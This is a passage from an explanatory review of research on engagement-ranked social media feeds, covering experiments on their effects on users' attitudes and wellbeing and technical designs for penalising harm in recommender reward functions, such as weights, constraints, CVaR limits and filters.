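The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded four people who didn't have one. The researchers also told participants to engage instinctively, which favoured impulsive choices. In interviews, the same 20 people built a feed for a fictional user from 15 posts. Their feeds resembled an engagement-ranked version even less than randomly ordered feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources near the top. Choosing for someone else makes it easier to be candid, but it may also make people more high-minded than they would be when choosing for themselves.

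People's stated interests can also be too incomplete to build a feed on. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news readers with their clicks. For 77% of readers, the stated interests included the category they clicked most, compared with 55% to 62% when the interests were shuffled. But on average, only about 23% of the categories on either a reader's stated list or their most-clicked list were on both. A recommender that used only the stated list would have missed much of what these people chose to read.

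The largest experiment on the question had mixed results. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested two recommenders on 6,488 people. One was trained to predict what people actually wanted to read, and the other what they would ideally want to read. Where the recommendations differed, 52% of people chose to read the article matched to their actual preference and 40% chose the one matched to their ideal. Readers also enjoyed the "actual" articles more (4.0 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale), but the "ideal" articles left them feeling better off (3.9 against 3.2) and slightly more inclined to use the service again.

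Engagement therefore reflected people's enjoyment, which they valued, but not their own judgement of whether the article had done them any good. That judgement may be partly aspirational, since readers may feel they ought to benefit more from personal finance tips than from a celebrity paternity scandal. Still, the greater willingness to return is awkward for a company that uses clicks as a proxy for retention.

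Ranking by stated preference can also narrow a feed. Milli and colleagues kept the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not tilt further towards the reader's side.

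Kim and colleagues found no such narrowing. Their participants' feeds mixed left and right about as much as the engagement-ranked feed did. But the researchers had deliberately included both sides in the pool, and several participants explicitly aimed for balance on behalf of their fictional user. Milli's participants chose for themselves, and Twitter's ranking had already selected half of their pool, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Epstein, whose colleagues have built a tool that re-ranks feeds by users' stated values, told Stanford HAI that such feeds could end up echoing little more than personal tastes.

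## What engagement-ranked feeds do to the people who use them

A ranking can fill a feed with angry posts without making readers angrier, because people may skim past the posts or discount them. A few randomised experiments have measured the ranking's effects on users, mostly on their political attitudes. In other experiments, researchers paid people to leave a platform, which provides better evidence about wellbeing but much weaker evidence about the ranking.

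### Replacing the ranking with chronological order

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest ranking experiment, which ran for three months around the 2020 American presidential election. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to give some users a feed with the newest posts first, while others kept the usual ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

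People with chronological feeds spent about a fifth less time on them than people who kept the ranked feeds. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that those who kept the ranking spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79). *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) mistakenly gives the drop as 73%. Some of the lost time went to rival apps, with TikTok use up by 36% and YouTube use up by 20%.

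On Facebook, the chronological order also cut uncivil posts by 43%, from about 3.2% of the feed, but it increased material from untrustworthy sources by 69%, from about 2.6%. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, polarisation over issues or affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party).

Two companion experiments on Facebook made narrower changes, with similar results. One removed every reshared post. This cut political news by more than half and left people knowing less about the news, but did not significantly affect their political attitudes. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including belief in false claims.

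These results are reassuring about polarisation, but they don't isolate the effect of rewarding engagement, because a chronological feed removes the ranking formula's penalties along with its engagement term. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* makes the related criticism that a chronological feed places no penalty on hyperactive accounts competing for attention. The rise in untrustworthy material suggests that Facebook's ranking had been suppressing some of it. To isolate the effect of the engagement term, an experiment would have to change only that term's weight.

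The participants' friends kept their ranked feeds, so the ranking still influenced which posts those friends saw and shared. Most participants had presumably used a ranked feed for years, so any lasting effect on their opinions could have happened long before 2020.

### Turning the ranking on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X, which lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants (1,206 people) had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure what happens when the ranking is turned on.

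The effects below are in standard deviations. Only the first two figures in the middle column are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

For example, about 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The views of people who turned the ranking off did not shift back. That group was three times as large, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect.

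This may be partly because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through the ranked feed. After the experiment, people who had switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched. If Facebook's ranking had similar effects before 2020, replacing it for three months would not have undone them.

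However, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who accept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but could not rule out a difference in personality, such as a stronger wish for control. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. Most participants reported their own compliance, and 85% said they had stayed on the assigned feed always or most of the time.

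The rightward direction of the shift is probably specific to X in 2023 and the posts available there. Another platform that rewards replies and reposts just as heavily could shift its users' views in a different direction or not at all.

### Moving only the hostile posts

Neither the Meta experiments nor the X experiment changed how people felt about the opposing party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, managed to do so in a week by moving one kind of post. (*Science* published the study in 2025.)

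In the summer of 2024, researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X and had them install a browser extension that could reorder the For You feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. After three days with the normal feed, some participants spent a week with the flagged posts pushed far down, and others had extra flagged posts inserted. Control groups kept the normal order.

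People rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-run trend in American polarisation. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so no one has shown the effect to be as durable as that comparison makes it sound.

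Participants also rated their emotions on a 100-point scale in short surveys inside the feed. Anger was about 5 points lower when they saw fewer hostile posts and about 5 points higher when they saw more. Sadness followed the same pattern, with changes of about 4 points. Neither emotion differed significantly by the final survey, so these effects were probably brief.

This experiment may have affected feelings when the others did not because it changed the content of feeds much more. Flagged posts made up about 10.6% of participants' feeds, and the treatment cut exposure to them by 91%, or nearly 10 percentage points. Facebook's chronological feed cut uncivil posts, a different measure of hostility, by less than 1.5 percentage points, and it also added other material that might have had the opposite effect.

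Pushing flagged posts to the bottom is equivalent to adding a very heavy penalty to X's existing formula. The experiment shows that a strong penalty with a good harm signal can change what users feel, at least for a week in an election season, but not how much of the hostility in the feed was due to X's engagement term. The flagged posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts as a whole drew more than non-political ones.

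Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss of engagement, but their study was too small to rule one out. The repost rate was 0.46% among people who saw fewer hostile posts and 0.74% in the control group. That difference would matter to a company considering such a penalty if it held up among millions of users.

### Leaving the platform

Most experiments on wellbeing have had people stop using a platform entirely. The largest, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election. It offered a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. The rest received $25 to deactivate for one week, so that everyone experienced leaving and the two groups differed by five weeks. Afterwards, participants reported how often they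 had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

Here are the results alongside those of three other treatments. All the outcomes are indices of wellbeing or emotional state, though the questions varied.

| Treatment | Length | Improvement (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook deactivated, 2020 | five extra weeks | 0.060 |
| Instagram deactivated, 2020 | five extra weeks | 0.041 |
| Facebook deactivated, 2018 | four weeks | 0.09 |
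| Payment for using six phone apps less, 2020 | three weeks | 0.09 |
| Self-set time limits on apps, 2020 | up to six weeks | 0.04 (not significant) |

The Instagram result loses statistical significance after an adjustment for the 61 outcomes in the wider study, but the estimates all point in the same direction. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a deactivation experiment during the 2022 French presidential election and pools its result with earlier ones, giving an estimate of 0.05 for Facebook. For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite an average improvement of 0.27 from psychological interventions. Leaving Facebook for a few weeks therefore seems to help people slightly, on average.

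These estimates apply to people who would leave a platform for $25 a week, and those who depend on it most may have refused. Participants also knew what they had given up, which could have affected their answers.

Deactivation also makes it hard to isolate the effect of a reward function, because it removes the ranking along with friends' photographs, groups, advertisements and notifications. Its effect depends, too, on what people do instead. Tracking software showed that people spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other phone apps. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with other apps, some of which probably had engagement-ranked feeds.

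Suppose that an hour on Facebook gives someone 3 points of wellbeing through news of friends and takes away 4 because the ranking puts quarrels at the top, while an hour on the app they would use instead has no effect. Leaving Facebook would improve this person's wellbeing by 1 point, and a ranking without the quarrels would improve it by 4. Now suppose the 4 points are lost to envy of friends' holidays, which would appear in any order of posts. Leaving would still improve wellbeing by 1 point, but changing the ranking would not help. A deactivation experiment would find the same 1-point gain in both cases, so it could not show whether a better ranking would help.

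### How much use is unwanted

Wellbeing surveys also miss many users' complaint that they spend longer on these apps than they mean to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure this in *Digital Addiction*. They define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which use today increases the desire to use tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

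In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit formation, they paid a random group $2.50 for each hour the group cut from its use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three after that.

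To test for self-control problems, another random group was given the option to set daily limits that would block an app once time ran out. Of this group, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. People were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three more weeks with the feature, which someone who trusts their own future choices would have little reason to do.

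The economists then combined the two results in a model. Self-control problems add about 22 minutes a day directly, and habit formation adds more because each day's extra use increases use the next day. The model predicts that people without self-control problems would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a 31% reduction.

That figure depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade. It also covers web browsers, which people use for much besides social media. The sample did not represent all American adults, though reweighting it to match them makes the estimate larger. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), adds that short video feeds have grown enormously since the experiment, so the figure could be quite different today.

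Participants also vary widely around the average. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. People who overuse a product may still gain from it overall. The brief puts the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American social media users, while estimates of a single platform's value to its users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

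An agent rewarded for minutes of use earns as much from the 48 unwanted minutes as from the same number of wanted ones. But this experiment did not vary the ranking, so it cannot show how many of the unwanted minutes the ranking causes. Guess and colleagues' chronological feed reduced time by a fifth, which shows that ranking adds minutes, but their experiment did not establish whether people had wanted those minutes. The three economists call for more research on the difference between features people would rather not have and features that are simply entertaining.

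### A simulated user with two decision systems

*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism by which a recommender could produce compulsive use. The paper, presented at the autonomous agents conference AAMAS, uses a simulation with no human participants.

The simulated user has a habitual system, which learns from repeated experience which actions have paid off, and a goal-directed system, which uses a model of the world to work out where an action will lead. Each system assigns a value, Q, to taking action a in situation s. The user acts on a weighted average:

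**Q(s, a) = β × Q_goal(s, a) + (1 − β) × Q_habit(s, a)**

β (beta) runs from 0, for a creature of pure habit, to 1, for a pure planner. Suppose habit values scrolling at 4 and stopping at 1, while planning values scrolling at 1 and stopping at 3. At β = 0.3, scrolling is worth 3.1 and stopping 1.6, so the user scrolls on. At β = 0.7, scrolling is worth 1.9 and stopping 2.4, so the user stops. With these numbers the switch comes at β = 0.6.

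In the simulation, the user can pursue a healthy goal, wait, or accept a recommendation. A short session has a 50% chance of becoming a long one, and long sessions can have unpleasant after-effects. The recommender earns 1 point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses 1 when the user rejects it. Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

With this recommender, users for whom most content was addictive mostly ended up choosing short-term rewards over their long-term interest, while the others gradually left. Few settled into moderate use. The opt-out penalty, a point lost for each rejection, did little to protect the first group, presumably because users acting on habit seldom reject anything.

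The researchers then added a second module that earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one when a session runs long. Compulsive use fell, but many users eventually left the platform. When both modules learned from every interaction, moderate use became more stable and engagement did not fall.

The model fits some of the human evidence. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found both habit formation and self-control problems. The varied effects and the minority with very heavy unwanted use are also what one would expect if people differ in β. But the simulation's designers decided in advance which content was addictive, so it cannot show that real feeds contain such content or that a recommender would find it. It shows that if some content is addictive, a simple learner can exploit it without being designed to addict anyone.

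### The dispute over young people

Much of the public argument about feeds concerns teenagers, but the Meta experiments, the reranking experiment and the study of self-control enrolled only adults. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found similar effects among participants under 30, but they warn that their data provide no direct evidence about people under 18. They think teenagers may form habits more easily and notice their self-control problems less, but may also gain more from entertainment and social contact.

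Writers such as Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt argue that social media have contributed to the decline in young people's mental health. The decline is substantial. In their paper on deactivating social media accounts, Allcott and colleagues cite an index of young people's emotional state that worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022.

Some of the best causal evidence for this view comes from Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), which found that Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health. A rollout reaches a student's friends as well as the student, so it can capture social pressures that an experiment on individuals would miss. However, Facebook had no news feed at the time, so engagement ranking can't have caused the harm.

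In the 2020 deactivation experiment, women aged 18 to 24 appeared to get most of the benefit of leaving Instagram, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result could be due to chance. In their 2026 brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 which suggest that restricting phones in schools can improve pupils' wellbeing, academic performance or both. These policies remove the whole phone for part of the day, so the studies are even weaker evidence about ranking than the deactivation experiment is.

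Sceptics have good reason to be cautious about the rest of the literature. Most of it is correlational (one 2022 meta-analysis covered 226 such studies), and a correlation could arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time on their phones. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard correlational methods to their deactivation data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. The experimental effects are also small. The average gain from leaving Instagram is about a ninth of the 0.37 decline.

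That last comparison may understate the harm, because one person leaving for five weeks is very different from a whole generation growing up without the product. Someone who leaves alone can lose touch with friends who stay. Bursztyn and colleagues (2025), whose work the brief describes, found that social media appear to benefit users considered individually, but that the total effect is negative once harm to non-users is included. If the same is true of teenagers, experiments on individuals could find small effects even if the collective harm is larger.

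Social media seems likely to harm some young people, but the size of the harm is uncertain and the share due to ranking is unknown. Australia's 2024 law barring under-16s from major platforms changes access for a whole age group at once, so it may eventually provide better evidence of how the platforms affect young people collectively. It will not isolate the effect of ranking, because teenagers who comply lose both the ranked feed and their friends' posts.

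## Ways to attach a penalty: weights, limits and filters

Engineers who want an agent to do less harm can put a price on harm, cap it, or remove harmful items before the agent chooses. These designs can lead to different behaviour even when they use the same harm signal. Suppose a video feed could follow either of two policies, with these averages per session:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
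| Minutes of use | 30 | 36 |
| Harmful exposures | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Opt-outs | 0.005 | 0.010 |

Someone who opened the feed once a day would see a harmful clip about every 50 days under A and every 25 days under B.

### A price on harm

The simplest design is the weighted sum, R = m − λh − μo. The agent's choice depends on the two weights:

| λ | μ | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
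| 100 | 0 | 28 | 32 | B |
| 300 | 0 | 24 | 24 | either |
| 400 | 0 | 22 | 20 | A |
| 100 | 1,000 | 23 | 22 | A |

B gives 6 more minutes for 0.02 more harmful exposures, or 300 minutes per exposure. If λ is below 300 and opt-outs carry no penalty, the agent chooses B. In the last row λ is still 100, but the extra opt-outs under B subtract another 5 minutes, which makes A the better choice. The opt-out penalty reduces harm here only because harmful exposures and opt-outs rise together. It would not reduce exposure to harmful clips that people kept watching without complaint.

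A weighted sum treats every exposure as equally bad, so it penalises ten exposures for one person as much as one exposure each for ten people. It also assumes that someone can say how many minutes of engagement offset one exposure. Companies can leave that choice to software. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a deployed method that adjusts the weights to maximise one overall goal, such as long-term retention. If a company set λ this way to maximise retention, λ would reflect how many users the harm drives away, and it could end up near zero for content that hurts people without driving them away.

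### A price that depends on the user

The price can also vary from person to person, as it does in RankAid, the re-ranking method for people at risk of suicide. In simplified notation, *First, do no harm* gives the score as:

**score = relevance − λ × v × risk + b × v × comfort**

Here v is the user's vulnerability, b is the weight on the bonus for calming content, and any negative total becomes zero. The researchers set both weights to 0.2. They rated the thriller *Copycat* at 0.70 for risk and 0.30 for comfort, and *Toy Story* at 0.05 for risk and 0.85 for comfort. If the predicted relevance to a user is 0.60 for *Copycat* and 0.50 for *Toy Story*, *Copycat* ranks first when v is 0. When v is 1, *Copycat* scores 0.52 and *Toy Story* scores 0.66. *Toy Story* moves ahead when v passes about 0.42.

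The researchers tested RankAid on MovieLens 1M, a public collection of film ratings. They had a language model, Qwen 3.5, read each film's synopsis and rate it as an expert psychologist might, and it labelled 18% of the films harmful. They then simulated users whose vulnerability rose from 0 to 1:

| Vulnerability | Harmful films in the top ten | Therapeutic films in the top ten | Ranking accuracy (NDCG) |
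|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 53.2% | 0.220 |
| 0.56 | 0% | 93.8% | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0% | 97.0% | 0.150 |

NDCG measures how well a ranking puts the films a person rated highly near the top. It fell by about a third, which the researchers consider an acceptable trade-off. When vulnerability reached 0.56, most of that drop had occurred and the harmful share was already zero.

These results show that the formula can reorder a list as intended, but they provide little evidence about people in crisis. The simulation used the same labels to adjust the ranking and to measure its success, so a harmful share of zero means only that no film Qwen had labelled harmful reached the top ten. It also treated each user's vulnerability as known. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible* (2025) proposes a broader design that tracks the user's mood, readiness and risk, and rewards long-term wellbeing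 alongside engagement, but it leaves testing to future work.

### A limit on average harm

Instead of setting a price, a company can decide how much harm it will accept. The standard way to write this down is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward at each step. The constrained version adds a cost at each step and a limit, d, on the expected total cost:

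**maximise E[m₀ + γm₁ + γ²m₂ + …]**

**subject to E[h₀ + γh₁ + γ²h₂ + …] ≤ d**

E is the expected value under the policy, and γ is the discount factor. For policies A and B, it is enough to compare averages per session. If the limit is 0.03 harmful exposures per session, A meets it and B does not. An agent that uses A for half its sessions and B for the other half also meets the limit, averaging 33 minutes and 0.03 exposures. That is 3 minutes more than A alone, but the sessions using B average 0.04 exposures, which is above the limit.

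Whether that is acceptable depends on what the limit is for. Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, distinguish cumulative constraints, which apply to a total, from instantaneous ones, which must hold at every step. If the limit of 0.03 applied to each session separately, the agent could use only A.

A common way to enforce a cumulative limit is to let the price adjust itself. The algorithm starts with some λ, finds the policy with the best weighted sum, measures its harm H, and updates the price:

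**new λ = λ + η × (H − d)**

η (eta) sets the size of the step, and λ never goes below zero. The adjustable price is called a Lagrange multiplier. It rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls while harm is below it. Suppose λ starts at 50, η is 10,000 and there is no opt-out penalty:

| Round | λ | Policy chosen | Harmful exposures | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | B | 0.04 | +100 |
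| 2 | 150 | B | 0.04 | +100 |
| 3 | 250 | B | 0.04 | +100 |
| 4 | 350 | A | 0.02 | −100 |
| 5 | 250 | B | 0.04 | +100 |

From here on, λ moves back and forth between 250 and 350, and the agent alternates between B and A. The algorithm has found the break-even value of 300 without anyone calculating it. But the agent exceeded the limit in each of the first three rounds, which matters if it is learning from real users.

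A limit has a clear advantage over a fixed weight when the content changes. Suppose a new kind of clip raises B's average session to 42 minutes, with the same harm as before. At a fixed λ of 400, B now scores 26 and A scores 22, so the feed switches to B and harmful exposures double. With a limit, λ would rise until it passed the new break-even value of 600. This would keep harm at the limit on average, but only the harm that the signal detects.

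### Policies that no price selects

Another policy, C, gives 32 minutes and 0.03 harmful exposures. C scores higher than A only if λ is below 200, and higher than B only if λ is above 400. No value of λ satisfies both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects C.

On a graph of minutes against harm, C lies below the straight line between A and B. Maximising a weighted sum cannot find a policy below such a line, whatever the weight. Adjusting λ automatically does not solve this, because the algorithm still maximises a weighted sum in every round.

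A company that cares only about averages loses nothing by missing C, since alternating between A and B gives 33 minutes for the same average harm. But if the company wants every session to stay within a harm limit of 0.03, C is the best policy, with 2 more minutes than A. To find C, the software has to check each policy directly against the limit.

### Kuaishou's constraints

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, has published one of the more detailed accounts of a constrained decision process in a real feed. In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) maximise watch time while keeping likes, follows, shares and other interactions above minimum levels. These constraints protect other kinds of engagement, so meeting them would not necessarily make the feed safer. According to the 2022 version of the work, watch time comes first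 because companies compete for people's limited attention, while shares and comments "could be sacrificed mildly".

Watch time is recorded for every video, but a viewer may go through dozens without sharing one. When a single model learns the value of the combined reward, watch time can dominate rarer signals such as shares. Kuaishou's method therefore first trains a separate policy for each kind of interaction. It then trains the main policy to maximise watch time, with a penalty for choosing videos very differently from those separate policies. Here λ sets how closely the main policy must follow them.

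One offline test bears on harm, because it included a negative response that the dataset calls "hate". This response followed only 0.048% of the recorded views, or about one in 2,100. The researchers compared several methods with a policy that imitated the platform's past recommendations:

| Method | Watch time | Likes | "Hate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, one value model | +1.7% | +12.6% | +28.1% |
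| Weighted sum, separate value models | +1.1% | +11.0% | −8.5% |
| Pareto method | −7.4% | −4.9% | −57.0% |
| Two-stage method | +2.2% | +18.8% | −18.8% |

When the agent used a single value model, "hate" became more common even though the reward penalised it. It became less common when the agent estimated the value of each response separately, so much of the failure probably came from how the agent learned the penalty's value.

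The Pareto method searches for a policy that cannot improve on one measure without getting worse on another, and it gives watch time no special priority. It cut "hate" responses by more than half but reduced watch time by 7.4%. The researchers rejected this trade because watch time was their main goal, though a company more concerned about unwanted videos might accept it. All these figures are estimates from reweighted logs of the 150 most-viewed videos. The figures in the last column are probably imprecise because there were so few "hate" responses.

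The researchers also tested values of λ from 0.00001 to 0.1. Watch time fell as λ rose, but interactions peaked at 0.0001 and fell on either side, so too strong a constraint reduced the interactions it was meant to protect.

In a live test, the two-stage method raised watch time by 0.38%, shares by 3.4% and downloads by 1.7% compared with Kuaishou's default ranker, while comments fell by 0.6%. A weighted-sum method raised watch time by 0.31% but reduced shares by 0.7% and comments by 1.3%. The test ran for one day after training, and its published results do not include "hate" or any other measure of harm. Kuaishou then launched the two-stage method across the platform.

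The formal problem sets a minimum for each interaction, but the method works more like a fixed weight. Engineers choose λ in advance, and it does not rise if comments fall below the minimum. Cai and colleagues say they fixed the multiplier for one of the weighted-sum methods in the 2022 live test because the constraint level was hard to specify in practice. With a limit, engineers must decide how much harm to allow instead of how heavily to weigh it, which can be just as hard.

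YouTube has also used constraints in a live ranker, the Learned Ranking Function (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024). The ranker uses predictions of users' short-term behaviour to choose a list of videos for long-term satisfaction. A constraint algorithm keeps the trade-offs between its objectives stable.

### Protecting the worst-affected users

A feed can meet a limit on average harm while a few people receive most of the harm. Suppose two feeds each produce 30 harmful exposures in 1,000 sessions. The first produces one in each of 30 sessions, while the second produces ten in each of three sessions. Both average 0.03 harmful exposures per session, so a limit on the average treats them alike.

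Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm in the worst cases. At the 1% level, it is the average over the worst ten of these 1,000 sessions. The first feed has a CVaR of 1 exposure and the second has a CVaR of 3, so a limit of 2 would allow only the first. A similar measure, value at risk, is the level of harm at which the worst 1% begins. It is misleading here because the tenth-worst session has one exposure in the first feed and none in the second, which makes the second feed look safer.

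The result also depends on how many sessions count as the worst. At the 5% level, CVaR covers 50 sessions and equals 0.6 for both feeds. A smaller group of sessions reveals concentrated harm better but leaves the agent fewer examples to learn from.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a recommender by Singh and colleagues that uses CVaR in this way. The agent maximises positive feedback while a constraint limits users' cumulative exposure to "health risk". This constraint is much closer to a safety limit than Kuaishou's, because it applies to harm, adds up exposure over a sequence of recommendations and gives special weight to bad outcomes.

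Guarding against bad outcomes usually lowers the average reward. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) tested CVaR constraints on a system that recommends advertisements. The constrained algorithms had lower average rewards than ordinary ones but did better in their worst cases. A bad case here meant a low reward for the advertising system, so the result supports the mathematics but doesn't show that the constraints benefited the people who saw the advertisements.

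Another approach is to ask whether each person would have been better off with a different action. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a weight times the probability that someone does worse than they would have under a reference action. In their example, four patients each receive either surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but leaves patients worse off than medication would have in half of the eight decisions. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and leaves patients worse off in only a quarter of the decisions.

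For a feed, the reference action might be a chronological list. Comparing a recommendation with that list would separate the harm the recommendation causes from harm the user would have had anyway. But nobody can observe the same person's outcomes under both actions, so the calculation needs an assumption about how closely the two outcomes are related. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of assumptions, since nobody can tell from the data which one is right. They tested the method on simulations and HIV treatment data, not on recommenders.

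### Filters

A filter removes items before the agent chooses among them, as X does with posts from blocked accounts. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a filter a shield. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) compares shields with penalties for content that attracts engagement immediately but causes harm later. A temporary penalty may suppress the content, but the same harmful pattern can return once the penalty fades. A shield keeps blocking the content, but it can block more than necessary.

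Filters depend on the software correctly identifying which items to remove, so they work less well when the classifier passes harmful items or removes harmless ones. Even an accurate filter can miss harm that accumulates over many items. Suppose a filter removes every clip with more than a 5% chance of being harmful. Twenty clips with a 4% chance each would all pass, and together they would produce an expected 0.8 harmful exposures, 20 times as many as a session under policy B.

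The cut-off itself can come from data. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, use a statistical method called conformal risk control to keep the expected share of unwanted recommendations below a chosen target. The ranker scores each video, and the filter keeps those at or above a threshold. The researchers then take n users whose data they have set aside and measure what share of the remaining recommendations those users flagged as unwanted. They choose the lowest threshold for which:

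**n/(n + 1) × measured share + 1/(n + 1) ≤ target**

The extra 1/(n + 1) allows for the possibility that the next user fares much worse. For a target of 1%, the measured share must be no more than about 0.9% with 999 users, and zero with 99.

The guarantee holds if new users resemble those in the sample and if raising the threshold never increases the share of unwanted videos. The second condition can fail when the filter shortens the list, because one unwanted video in a list of five is a larger share than one in ten. De Toni and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with videos the user has already watched and not reported.

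The method was developed using data from 7,601 Kuaishou users who had given negative feedback at least once in a month. Videos a user has already watched are not always safe replacements, since more than 8% of these users reported a video on the second viewing after not reporting it on the first. Kuaishou also showed about 8% of the users a video they had already reported, which a simple filter on past reports would have prevented.

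In tests on the Kuaishou data, the method reduced unwanted recommendations, and the size of the reduction could be controlled by changing the target. But the guarantee is an average across users, so some people can still see far more unwanted videos than the target. It also covers only videos that people flag, and 60% of the users in the sample flagged no more than one video in a thousand.

### Priority orderings

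A company can also rank its goals. Under a strict priority ordering, the agent first looks for the least harmful policy and considers engagement only to break ties. It would choose A over B even if B offered 300 minutes, or if B's harm were only 0.0001 higher. Two policies rarely have exactly the same predicted harm, so engagement would almost never affect the choice, and the agent would usually choose an empty feed.

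A tolerance makes the ordering more practical. Suppose the agent may choose any policy within 0.01 exposures of the least harmful one. A has the least harm, at 0.02, so both A and C qualify. The agent chooses C, the policy that no weighted sum could select, because it adds 2 minutes.

The tolerance is relative to the safest available policy, so it offers less protection when every option is bad. If the safest policy produced 0.10 harmful exposures per session, the agent could accept 0.11. A fixed limit of 0.03 would rule out every policy, so the company would have to find safer content or switch the feed off.

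## Why a penalty can leave behaviour unchanged

A company can measure harm perfectly, subtract it from the reward, and still get the same feed it would have had without the penalty. Sometimes the arithmetic is wrong, for example because minutes and harm are added up over different periods. In other cases the formula is correct, but the training method ignores part of it, or the penalty fades before the harm becomes apparent.

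### Mismatched scales

Policies A and B from the previous section average 30 and 36 minutes per session, with 0.02 and 0.04 harmful exposures. At λ = 400, A wins by 22 to 20. Now suppose someone opens the feed seven times a week, and the software adds up the minutes from all seven sessions but subtracts the harm penalty only once per user:

| | Minutes over seven sessions | Penalty, subtracted once | Score |
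|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 210 | 8 | 202 |
| Policy B | 252 | 16 | 236 |

B now scores much higher than A. An engineer could make this mistake by subtracting an average rate of harm from a weekly total of minutes. λ is still 400 in the code, but the penalty is effectively 400/7, or about 57 minutes per exposure. The agent would not choose A until λ passed 2,100, seven times the correct break-even value of 300.

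Clipping rewards to a fixed range can weaken a penalty even more. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) discusses DQN, a system whose designers clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 so that one algorithm could learn many different Atari games. An agent trained this way maximises how often it earns rewards rather than their sum, so it may learn a quite different policy.

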